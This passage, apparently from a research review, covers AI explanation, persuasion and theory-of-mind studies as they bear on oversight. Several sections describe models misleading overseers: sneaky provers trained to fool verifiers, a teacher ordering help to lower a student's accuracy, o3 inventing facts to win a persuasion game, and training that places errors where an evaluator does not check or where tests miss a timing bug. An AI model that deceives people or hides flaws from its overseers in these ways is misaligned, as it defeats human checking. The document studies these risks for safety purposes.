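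Vázquez and colleagues showed 32 people an explanation, asked what tone, format and level of detail they preferred, and then showed them a new version. In the construction case, the AI experts raised 21 of their ratings and lowered 10. The four domain experts raised 3 and lowered 7, yet almost all of them gave a score of 4 or 5 when asked whether the new version had helped them understand the plan better. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers suggest that people can like an explanation less and still feel that it helped them understand.

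### Improving understanding

Joshi and colleagues also asked people whether GPT-4's explanations told them anything new that they could connect to what they knew. They used only explanations that raters had matched to the intended level, but people with graduate degrees in physics still found the graduate-level explanation informative for only 19% of the questions. Apparently an explanation can seem suited to graduates and still tell them little. On average, people found the web texts about 20% more informative, in relative terms, than GPT-4's explanations. These results are based on what people said was new to them, and the study did not test what they had learned.

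Lee and colleagues' simulator measures learning by adding up how far the user advances on each concept. If s₀(v) is her state for concept v at the start and s_T(v) her state at the end, on a scale from 0 (unaware) to 3 (knows it well), her knowledge gain is

KG = Σ_v max(0, s_T(v) − s₀(v))

Among nine models that taught simulated novices, DeepSeek V4 produced the largest gain, 15.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 13.2. An AI rater nevertheless gave Gemini's conversations 8.39 out of 10 for quality and DeepSeek's only 6.50. DeepSeek explained more but also overloaded the novices more. Across all nine models, 65% of the concepts that assistants explained to novices were wasted because the novices either lacked the prerequisites or had too much to take in. With advanced users, 89% of the explained concepts were ones they already knew well. These users start out knowing 80% of the concepts well,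 so a lot of repetition is expected.

To check the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations between people and assistants that differed in teaching strategy or underlying model. They counted how often the simulator and the human results favoured the same assistant, leaving out comparisons where people's results hardly differed. The two agreed in 73% of comparisons on mathematics and 74% on questions from professional fields, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was highest for novices, at 23 of 25 comparisons. It is less clear whether updating the record of the user's knowledge makes the simulator more accurate. On overall quality, the simulator agreed with people in 77% of 22 comparisons, and a version whose record never changed agreed in 73%, a difference of one comparison.

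The mathematics participants also took tests before and after each conversation. Those who rated their conversations more highly tended to learn less (rank correlation −0.27), as did novices who thought the explanations fitted their level better (−0.32). Lee and colleagues do not establish why. Perhaps an assistant that does most of the work is pleasant to use but leaves the learner with little practice. The correlations are modest, but they are a reason not to use satisfaction as the reward when training models to explain, because it could favour conversations that teach people less.

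*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared learning from AI explanations with learning alone. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to split the suspect gates in half with each test. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four gives one bit of information, while one that separates one from seven gives 0.54. The analysis covered 144 people: 40 practised with feedback alone, 62 also read explanations of the strategy written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. All of them then attempted new problems with circuits, water pipes and sorted lists.

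AI judges had rated the method that produced the AI explanations highly. On two older tasks, they preferred its output to hand-written templates of a kind that people had learned from successfully. In the trial, however, Ai and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups on any type of problem. They then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone, but those who read the AI explanations did not. This result was exploratory, but it fits the researchers' suggestion that the AI explanations were too complex for the task. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, and did not penalise complexity.

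Neither the experts nor the models wrote for individual readers, so the trial does not show whether tailoring works. It does suggest that approval from AI judges poorly predicts what people will learn. This matters for RLAIF, where an AI judge's approval is the reward.

### Using a model of the student to help or to harm

Saha and colleagues tested whether a teacher benefits from modelling its student, using one language model as the teacher and a weaker one as the student. The student answers yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and normally writes its own reasoning first. The teacher can replace that reasoning with its own explanation, but only for a limited share of the questions. To choose them, it looks at a few examples of how the student answered with and without help. It then estimates the student's confidence in the right answer to each new question without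 help (ĉ_pre) and with help (ĉ_post). The expected utility of helping is

Û = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre

The teacher helps where Û is highest. The student answered 58% of the questions correctly alone and 63% when the teacher explained every question. When the teacher used Û to choose which questions to explain, the student reached 71% with help on only 40% of them. Helping with nearly all of them lowered the score because the teacher was sometimes wrong. The student reached 81% when the teacher could use the student's actual confidence instead of its own estimates, so a better model of the student would have made the teaching more effective.

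Tailoring the wording of explanations to the student mattered less, adding about 2 points when the teacher could explain a fifth of the questions. With larger models, the gain was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Choosing when to help worked best when the teacher had the correct answers. Without them, the benefit of explaining a fifth of the questions fell from as much as 7 points to about 2.

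The same estimates can be used to do harm. When the teacher began with the questions where Û was lowest, the student's accuracy fell to chance once the teacher had intervened on 60% of the questions. This was a drop of only about eight points, and the student adopted the explanations it received, whereas a person might question them. But the teacher needed no new ability to do this and only had to change the order of the questions. The persuader in Moore and colleagues' game similarly succeeds by choosing which true facts to reveal. So even if good explanation depends on knowing what the listener knows, an assistant with that knowledge still needs a reason to use it for the listener's benefit.

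### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers could try to supply that reason through the reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model at OpenAI, the prover, to write legible solutions to grade-school math problems, meaning solutions that are clear and easy to check. A smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. Ideally, the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to fool it by a prover of the same kind (soundness).

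Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds. The prover then practises in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do so. Let v be the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the role and 0 if it does not. In the theoretical version of the game, the reward r satisfies

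r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, and r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A helpful prover can gain only by making correct solutions more convincing, never by replacing a correct solution with a more convincing incorrect one. Ordinary RLHF can reward that replacement, because it rewards whatever the overseer prefers.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions in limited time. Training the prover only to get the right answer made it accurate, but its solutions became hard for people to check. When the prover was trained with the verifier instead, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. This prover was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. It had learned to write for a small language model, which also made its solutions clearer to people. This is good news for oversight, but it suggests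 that some of the benefit of good explanation comes from being clear to anyone, without tracking what a particular listener knows.

The verifier became harder to fool because it trained on the sneaky solutions, but people became worse at spotting the errors in them. The training therefore also produces a model that can mislead people more effectively when told to. To catch it, an overseer might need help from the verifier or an opposing critic, as in debate.

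The method also depends on knowing which solutions are correct, and this is easy for grade-school mathematics. Suppose the code reviewer's developers used it and counted a program as correct whenever it passed its tests. A program with a timing bug that the tests missed would count as correct, and the "helpful" prover would earn more reward the more convincingly it presented the faulty code.

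## The view that models persuade without modelling anyone's mind

Kirchner and colleagues' prover learned to write for a small verifier, and people found its solutions easier to check too. Persuasion may work similarly, since an argument that moves most listeners will probably move the next one, whatever she knows. Moore and colleagues argue that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, persuades people this way, without working out what they know or want. Their evidence comes from MindGames, the game in which a persuader must choose which facts to disclose to a target.

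### How the game works

The game's nine facts are the effects of three policy proposals on three things. A proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each thing. In one scenario, the proposals concern large language models, and the three things are the models' safety, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target gives a proposal a point for raising something it likes or lowering something it dislikes, and takes a point away for the reverse. It leaves out the four facts it doesn't know and chooses the proposal with the highest total.

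In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The target doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B both speeds up development and raises trust. The rules of the game determine how far apart the proposals' totals are, so we can set A's starting total to zero and work out the rest.

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
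|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

If the persuader discloses only that A speeds up development, the result is a tie and the target keeps its original choice. The persuader wins the game by also disclosing that C reduces safety, provided it says nothing about B's advantages.

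Which facts the persuader should disclose depends on the target. If this target disliked fast development, hearing about A's speed would put it off A. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" version, it has to ask for that information. Moore and colleagues treat success in the hidden version as the sign of planning theory of mind.

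A persuader can also win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are useful, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both useful facts then come up. The best number of random disclosures is six, which wins 7.5% of the time.

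### A target that ignores rhetoric

Moore and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different kind of target. The table shows how often the persuader won.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

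The program answers questions truthfully but gives no information unless asked, and it changes its choice only when the totals change. The games that humans played against it come from the team's earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Each figure in the first row is based on about 200 games.

In the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance. It disclosed 5.3 facts per game and asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times, while people disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 times. In one hidden game, o3 argued in three successive messages that its proposal would bring faster development and more public trust. It didn't ask whether the target liked those things until the fourth message, and the target disliked both.

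When o3 could see what the target knew and liked, it won about three times as often as people did. Seeing this information did not help people win more often.

### Targets who can be talked round

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as the target. They received assigned values and partial information, and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the hidden version, o3 now won about half its games, although it asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed version but not in the hidden one.

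The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden version, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded it in only 2% of the games. Almost all of their success therefore came from something the program does not respond to.

The human targets may not have been tricked. Judged by all nine facts, they almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. In the worked example, for example, A is worth more to the target than C once all the facts count, so a target who gives way to the persuader gains. People also volunteered information about what they wanted, and they may have settled ties in the persuader's favour.

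In the third experiment, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also try to change what a target cared about. One target, discussing ocean energy, told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3 responded to this concern by saying that its proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, and later added that a 2% royalty would go to local towns. o3 had invented both claims, neither of which was among the facts in the game, but the target chose its proposal.

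The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match the target's stated values, which removed 72% of o3's completed hidden games in this experiment and 78% of its revealed ones. With those games included, o3 no longer did significantly better in the revealed version than in the hidden one, but its lead over human persuaders remained significant in the revealed version and became significant in the hidden one.

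### Associative and causal theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with a causal theory of mind understands that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, while someone with an associative theory of mind only links cues about a person's mental state to the behaviour that usually follows.

Associations may be enough to win the revealed version. The persuader can match the target's listed likes against the facts, assuming that people choose what they like. In the hidden version, it also has to notice that it lacks this information and understand how the target's answers would change what it should disclose. People did about as well in both versions against the program, whereas o3 did well only in the revealed one. Moore and colleagues conclude that people can use a causal model of the target, and that o3 probably relies on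 associations.

They acknowledge that the results do not establish this. o3 might be bad at planning over several steps or lose track of what the target knows. It might also be at a disadvantage with a partner that never volunteers anything, since most conversations in its training data are more cooperative. GPT-4o, which interpreted messages for the program, may also have introduced errors. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater had marked as disclosing a fact.

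o3's success in the revealed version also needs explaining. To win 65% of those games, it had to predict quite reliably how new facts would change a target's choice, and people managed this much less often. Its weakness may therefore be a narrow one, a failure to ask questions before it starts to argue.

The 2025 study offers some support for this reading. Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, which won about 20% of its hidden games. It won 60% when shown an example of a successful game, and 80% when made to choose between asking and disclosing at every turn. Each variant covered only 20 games, and hinting that it could ask questions did not help. Still, o1-preview could evidently use the answers once it had them. Failing to seek them is a real failure by the definition of planning theory of mind, but a little training might remove it.

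### Persuading by volume

If o3 did not tailor its arguments, it must have persuaded people in some other way. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point to the amount of information AI systems provide. They had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text chats. The AI systems, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved listeners' opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did.

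The AI systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

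Hackenburg and colleagues did not test theory of mind, and they offer several explanations for the effect of volume. One is that a listener who hears more claims is more likely to hear the argument she finds most convincing. If so, a persuader can make up for not knowing her by making many claims. This approach fails against the MindGames program, where one fact too many can lose the game, but a human listener may ignore claims that don't interest her.

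MindGames gives this explanation only limited support. After controlling for message length and the type of persuader, Moore and colleagues found no significant link between the number of facts disclosed and success with human targets. But they counted only the nine facts in the game, not the details that o3 made up. Volume doesn't fully explain Hackenburg and colleagues' results either, because the restricted AI still matched the practised debaters.

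Giving a model information about its listener seems to make it only slightly more persuasive on political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and sometimes their age, gender and politics. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Tailoring looks more effective in a study cited by *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the people it was talking to.

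Age and politics reveal little about what someone knows, though, and an overseer may be harder to persuade than a survey participant. A code reviewer who approves a change only if the tests pass is more like the MindGames program. Confident prose won't make a failing test pass, so an assistant trying to get a bug past this reviewer needs to put it where the tests don't check.

### Tests of later models

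The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about their opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It was also the only player whose score rose as the programs became more sophisticated, and its choices fitted a mathematical model of a player who reasons about the opponent's reasoning.

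Such a fit describes the choices but may not describe the process that produced them. Another of Sohail and colleagues' results shows that a model's choices can improve even when its predictions are poor. In a game where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect, they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. Its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

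*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore measured beliefs and play separately. It used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places and programmed opponents whose exact expectations the researchers knew. GPT-5.4 had to estimate, from the record of earlier rounds, the probability an opponent assigned to the other player choosing each place. Its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. In a separate test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the better place 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96% of the time when the researchers gave it the true belief.

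o3 showed the same contrast in MindGames, doing well with information about the target's mind when it had it and badly when it had to find it out. Even the 96% does not show that GPT-5.4 understands beliefs as causes, because a simple rule could turn the supplied number into the right choice.

GPT-5 did better in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). It used actions to give other characters the required beliefs in about 80% of tasks, though shortcuts may explain some of this. None of these tests lets a model ask another player what they know, so they don't show whether GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 would win the hidden version of MindGames.

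### Finding blind spots by selection alone

A system may not need theory of mind even to exploit one particular overseer's ignorance. Suppose an evaluator checks only the first three steps of every five-step solution. A model gives her 100 wrong solutions, each with one error in a random step. She rejects about 60 and passes about 40, all with the error in step 4 or 5. Those 40 passed because she didn't check the steps that contained the errors, but someone who saw only them might think the model knew her habits and had hidden its errors from her.

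Training can make this accident routine. If developers train the model on the solutions that passed, it learns from examples in which any errors come in the last two steps, never in the first three. Eventually almost all of its wrong solutions might pass, compared with 40% at the start.

The evaluator would have little reason to suspect this, because her checking does improve the model's work. Suppose the model had also given her 100 correct solutions. She would accept all of these and the 40 wrong ones, so the share of correct solutions would rise from 50% before her check to 71% after it. The remaining errors would all be in steps she doesn't read.

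A match between a trained model's errors and its overseer's blind spots is therefore weak evidence that the model represents her mind, as it is for the robot hand and the agents in Lang and colleagues' proofs.

Changing the overseer, as in the example of the code assistant, would reveal the difference. Suppose a new evaluator checks steps 3, 4 and 5. The model shaped by selection would still make its errors in steps 4 and 5, and she would catch them all. Only further training on her verdicts would move the errors to steps 1 and 2. A system that models its overseer could move them as soon as it learned what she checks, before she gave any verdicts.

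Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek results may include an example of such a narrow skill. One model they trained with reinforcement learning averaged 38 out of a possible 50 points as the seeker against a program that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. Against GPT-5.4, it averaged −8.6. However, GPT-5.4 may be a harder opponent, and there are no scores for the model before training.

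Replacing the evaluator does not always distinguish the two kinds of system. If training included both evaluators and each had a recognisable way of writing, a model could learn a separate habit for each and switch between them according to the writing style. To rule this out, the new evaluator must be someone who did not appear in training, and the model must learn about her from a description.

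The difference also affects what overseers can do about their blind spots. If the evaluator picked three steps at random for each solution, she would catch an error 60% of the time wherever it was, and selection would no longer favour errors in any particular step. Modelling her wouldn't help a system either, unless it could predict her choice. But random checks don't help a reviewer who reads every line and still fails to recognise a timing bug, so that reviewer needs colleagues who know different things. Rotating reviewers would make it harder for selection to favour errors that any one person misses, but a system that modelled its overseers could still exploit each person's gaps if it knew who would review its work.

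## Whether models can work out what someone knows

Most tests of whether models can work out what someone knows use short stories and games in which characters see some events and miss others. Recent models do well on many of these tests, but their scores fall when they have to notice for themselves that someone's knowledge matters.

### From false-belief stories to harder tests

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions of false-belief tasks such as Sally-Anne. GPT-3.5 answered 93% correctly, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old child. For a later study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks that models could not have memorised. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do. The studies used different tasks,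 so the lower age does not mean GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-3.5.

Small changes to the stories soon cast doubt on the early result. In one story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent so that the finder could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief to her. Keller and Eisenmann note that a language model has never seen a transparent bag, so the mistake may have come more from misunderstanding the bag than from failing to reason about beliefs.

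*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) also found that models' social reasoning was brittle on tests that were harder to game. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on a wider set of tasks. People and all three models scored near the maximum on false-belief tasks. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony, but it struggled to detect a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people at detecting a faux pas, though *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* reports that it may simply have been biased towards attributing ignorance. The speaker in a faux pas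 never realises that the remark is hurtful, so a model that always answers "she didn't know" will be right every time.

The simpler benchmarks are now largely too easy for newer models. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider BigToM, a 2023 benchmark, saturated, with GPT-4o at 82% and Gemini 2.0 at 86%. Researchers have since built tests that ask only indirectly what a character believes, or that require the model to act on the answer.

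### Inferring who knows what

Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops beside an injured person deeper in the brush and doesn't come back when Mark calls. Will Mark look for the dog or phone for help?

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted published stories into 500 questions of this type. Each story contains a fact that the character cannot know, and the wrong answer is what the character would do if he knew it. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%. Two people, who answered 50 questions each, scored 92%. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older benchmark about where characters think objects are.

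Telling models to pay attention to what the character knew raised accuracy by an average of 15 points, and the best model reached 85%. So the models could track knowledge better than their first scores suggest, but often did not do so unprompted. One possible reason is that writers usually mention an injured stranger because somebody is about to find him, so a model that predicts how stories continue might choose the phone call. The two human testers mostly avoided this mistake without a hint.

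In a second task, models read 1,000 longer stories, half of them faulty because a character acts on something he cannot know, and had to identify the faulty ones. People were right 76% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 68% and GPT-5.4 60%. GPT-5.4 accepted 93% of the sound stories but flagged only 27% of the faulty ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite bias, flagging 86% of the faulty stories but accepting only 28% of the sound ones.

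A coding assistant with GPT-5.4's bias might assume that the reviewer has the same information it does. It would then fail to mention signs of a timing bug it had seen while writing the code, even though it wasn't trying to hide them.

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, examined the beliefs that models attribute to everyone in a story. A model might correctly answer that Bob will look for a ball in the box where he last saw it, yet wrongly suppose that Bob knows Alice has moved it and so expects her to look elsewhere. The researchers had models read 895 short stories and list the facts, each character's beliefs, and the characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs. They compared each list with a reference list using

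F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's statements that match the reference, and R is the share of the reference statements that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 62%. It scored 78% on facts but only 53% on characters' beliefs about the world. Mistral-Small scored 86% on facts and 42% on these beliefs.

The models then labelled beliefs from the reference lists in seven ways. The best overall accuracy was 86%, but models had trouble deciding whether information was private to one character, shared by some or public. They got this label right for 56% to 75% of the beliefs, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 50%.

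These scores depend on AI systems at several stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 73% against human ones on 21 stories. GPT-5 judged which statements matched, and replacing it with Llama-3.3 raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. The gap between the scores for facts and beliefs is more informative than the absolute scores because the same judge assessed both, though a fact that a story states outright is probably easier to match than a belief that it only implies.

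OmniToM also gives reason for caution about multiple-choice tests. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last on multiple-choice questions about the same stories. Some other models answered every question about a story correctly even though they attributed knowledge of an event to a character who had been absent.

### Deciding whether to tell, ask or stay silent

An assistant that knows what its reviewer has missed still has to decide whether to tell her. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests such decisions with a game. The model and a teammate play against two opponents in a room with several containers. Players put objects into the containers, move them around, and enter or leave the room. The game master then announces which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before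 the answer, the model can tell another player what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, while passing loses nothing.

Suppose the teammate sees a ball go into the box and leaves, and someone then swaps the ball for a banana. If the teammate has to answer, the model should tell them about the banana. If the teammate had stayed and seen the swap, the model should pass. If an opponent has to answer, the model should pass or lie.

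Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When the models had to act without first writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at all the tasks, including recognising their own ignorance.

Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. In one example, an opponent puts an apple in the box, then the model leaves the room while the others stay. The model will have to name what is in the box, and it should ask its teammate first because somebody may have moved the apple. GPT-5 asked when it could reason in writing, but chose to pass when it could not.

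Ackerman then replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The table gives the average scores of seven of the more capable models when they answered without written reasoning.

| What the model has to distinguish | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
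| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

The score for recognising one's own ignorance is an imperfect measure, because a player who recognises it may still do better by not asking. Asking loses half a point but leads to a correct answer worth one point, so it earns half a point in total. Passing earns one point if the apple is still there. A player who knows the apple might have moved, but thinks it is more than 50% likely to still be there, therefore does better on average by passing.

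But another result suggests that the weakness is real. When Ackerman asked six of the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, they were right only 62% of the time. They were right 95% of the time about whether their teammate knew, and when the teammate had a false belief, they correctly identified that belief in 99.7% of cases.

Models that answer Sally-Anne questions almost perfectly may therefore still act badly on the same information. When they didn't reason in writing, their most common mistake was telling people things unnecessarily, including a teammate who already had the right answer and even an opponent. Reasoning helped them hold back, and it also made them better at deception. They more often paid to mislead an opponent who had the right answer, and more often kept quiet when the opponent was already wrong. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI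 and Google lied less than their predecessors.

Recognising its own ignorance also helps an assistant work honestly. The code reviewer may know that a program will run on forty machines, but the assistant will ask about this only if it realises it may be missing something. In MindGames, o3 failed to ask questions despite its written reasoning, so such reasoning does not always solve the problem.

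### Coordinating on shared knowledge

When two people have to make the same choice without communicating, they can settle on a Schelling point, an option that each expects the other to expect. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether models can keep their own knowledge separate from a partner's.

In one of their ten scenarios, two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one. If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. The surgeon knows the tailor has this information, so the surgeon should choose "scalpel" too. If neither knows the other's profession, the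 expected choice is "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games, so this is better than chance but still poor. Games often failed because the player with more information didn't account for what their partner didn't know.

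When neither player knew the other's profession, almost all the models failed unless the instructions told them to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without this hint. With the hint, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games.

The study is a small pilot without a human baseline, so it is unclear whether people would settle on "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. And because each model played with a copy of itself, two players might agree through shared habits without tracking each other's knowledge. The low scores of most models are therefore more informative than Gemini's high ones.

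### Giving someone a belief through action

Slater and colleagues asked models to produce beliefs instead of describing them. One goal in their test, NCP-ExploreToM, is to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model can do this by sending Olivia and the laptop to the break room, moving her to the cafeteria, and then taking the laptop to reception. Other goals concern beliefs about beliefs, and some tasks combine up to three goals.

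The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks. Forty people also attempted 15 tasks each, using a visual interface. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. The table separates goals that involve only true beliefs from those that involve a false one.

| Player | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| People | 89% | 55% |
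| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's advantage over people came entirely from tasks that required creating false beliefs. These take much more planning than tasks requiring true beliefs, because the player has to control what a character sees and when. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, matched GPT-5 on true beliefs but produced the required false beliefs in only one of 440 tasks.

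Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign for alignment that false beliefs were harder to produce. But the difference was only eight points for GPT-5, compared with 34 for people, so it offers little reassurance about more capable models. The test also doesn't measure whether a model would try to mislead anyone without being told to.

People performed more consistently than GPT-5 across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which may mean that GPT-5 relies partly on associations with particular words. However, the human participants first had to pass two practice tasks, and they may have had less reason to persist than someone with a real stake in the outcome.

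Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about who believed what. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks but produced the required beliefs in only 34%. GPT-5 produced the required beliefs in 74 tasks where it got at least one question wrong. A question-and-answer test can therefore overestimate one model's ability to produce beliefs and underestimate another's.

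### Whether the tests measure something simpler

A model can fail a theory-of-mind test without being bad at reasoning about minds, because it may misread who was in the room or lose track of where an object went. Yi and colleagues argue that many benchmarks mainly test the skills needed to avoid these mistakes, which they call parsing and state tracking.

To separate tracking events from reasoning about beliefs and goals, researchers had a language model translate each story into a list of events in a formal planning language. A program checked whether each event was possible and worked out its consequences. The model then answered the question using the program's record. If it still failed, the likely cause was its reasoning about beliefs or goals.

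On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for things at home, GPT-4o scored 61% when it reasoned through the stories unaided, 77% with the formal list of events, and 88% with the program's full record. People scored 82.5%. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people who act and talk, GPT-4o scored 42%, 80% and 89% under the same three conditions, compared with 93.5% for people. The researchers examined 40 of the remaining errors on these two benchmarks and attributed 27 to mistakes in reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations. They estimate that such mistakes account for only about eight percentage points of error.

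This estimate is probably too low, because the program's record includes who has seen each object and heard each remark. Working that out is a large part of knowing what someone knows, so the program had already done some of what a theory-of-mind test is meant to measure. The experiment still shows that GPT-4o can reason well from an accurate record.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found support for a related objection inside two open models. The models appear to solve false-belief stories partly with components that detect any mismatch between a representation and the present state of the world. A photograph, which has no mind, can also create such a mismatch if it shows an object where it was before somebody moved it. The researchers leave open whether the models also have components specific to beliefs.

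The parsing and tracking objection applies to some of the newer tests more than others. It hardly applies to the coordination game, where nothing moves and the instructions state who knows what. Most models still failed the game, often because they ignored or misstated this information.

The stories in Yang and colleagues' first task average only 93 words, and the crucial fact never changes. In their second task, the researchers highlighted both the faulty event and the information that the character could not have. GPT-5.4's score for locating the fault rose only from 0.12 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.61 when they also told the model to check what the character could know, so finding the relevant sentences was evidently not the main difficulty.

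Ackerman's results fit the objection better, since models improved a lot when given a list of what everyone knew. But adding irrelevant events to the stories had little consistent effect on models that answered without written reasoning. Their accuracy fell when the stories contained more changes in what the characters knew or believed. These models had trouble keeping track of people's knowledge, which an assistant would also need to do for its overseer.

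The objection is strongest against NCP-ExploreToM. Its characters obey every instruction and form beliefs by fixed rules, so a player could succeed by simulating those rules and searching for a sequence of moves that works. The same method would be enough to mislead someone whose beliefs followed such rules.

### From story characters to overseers

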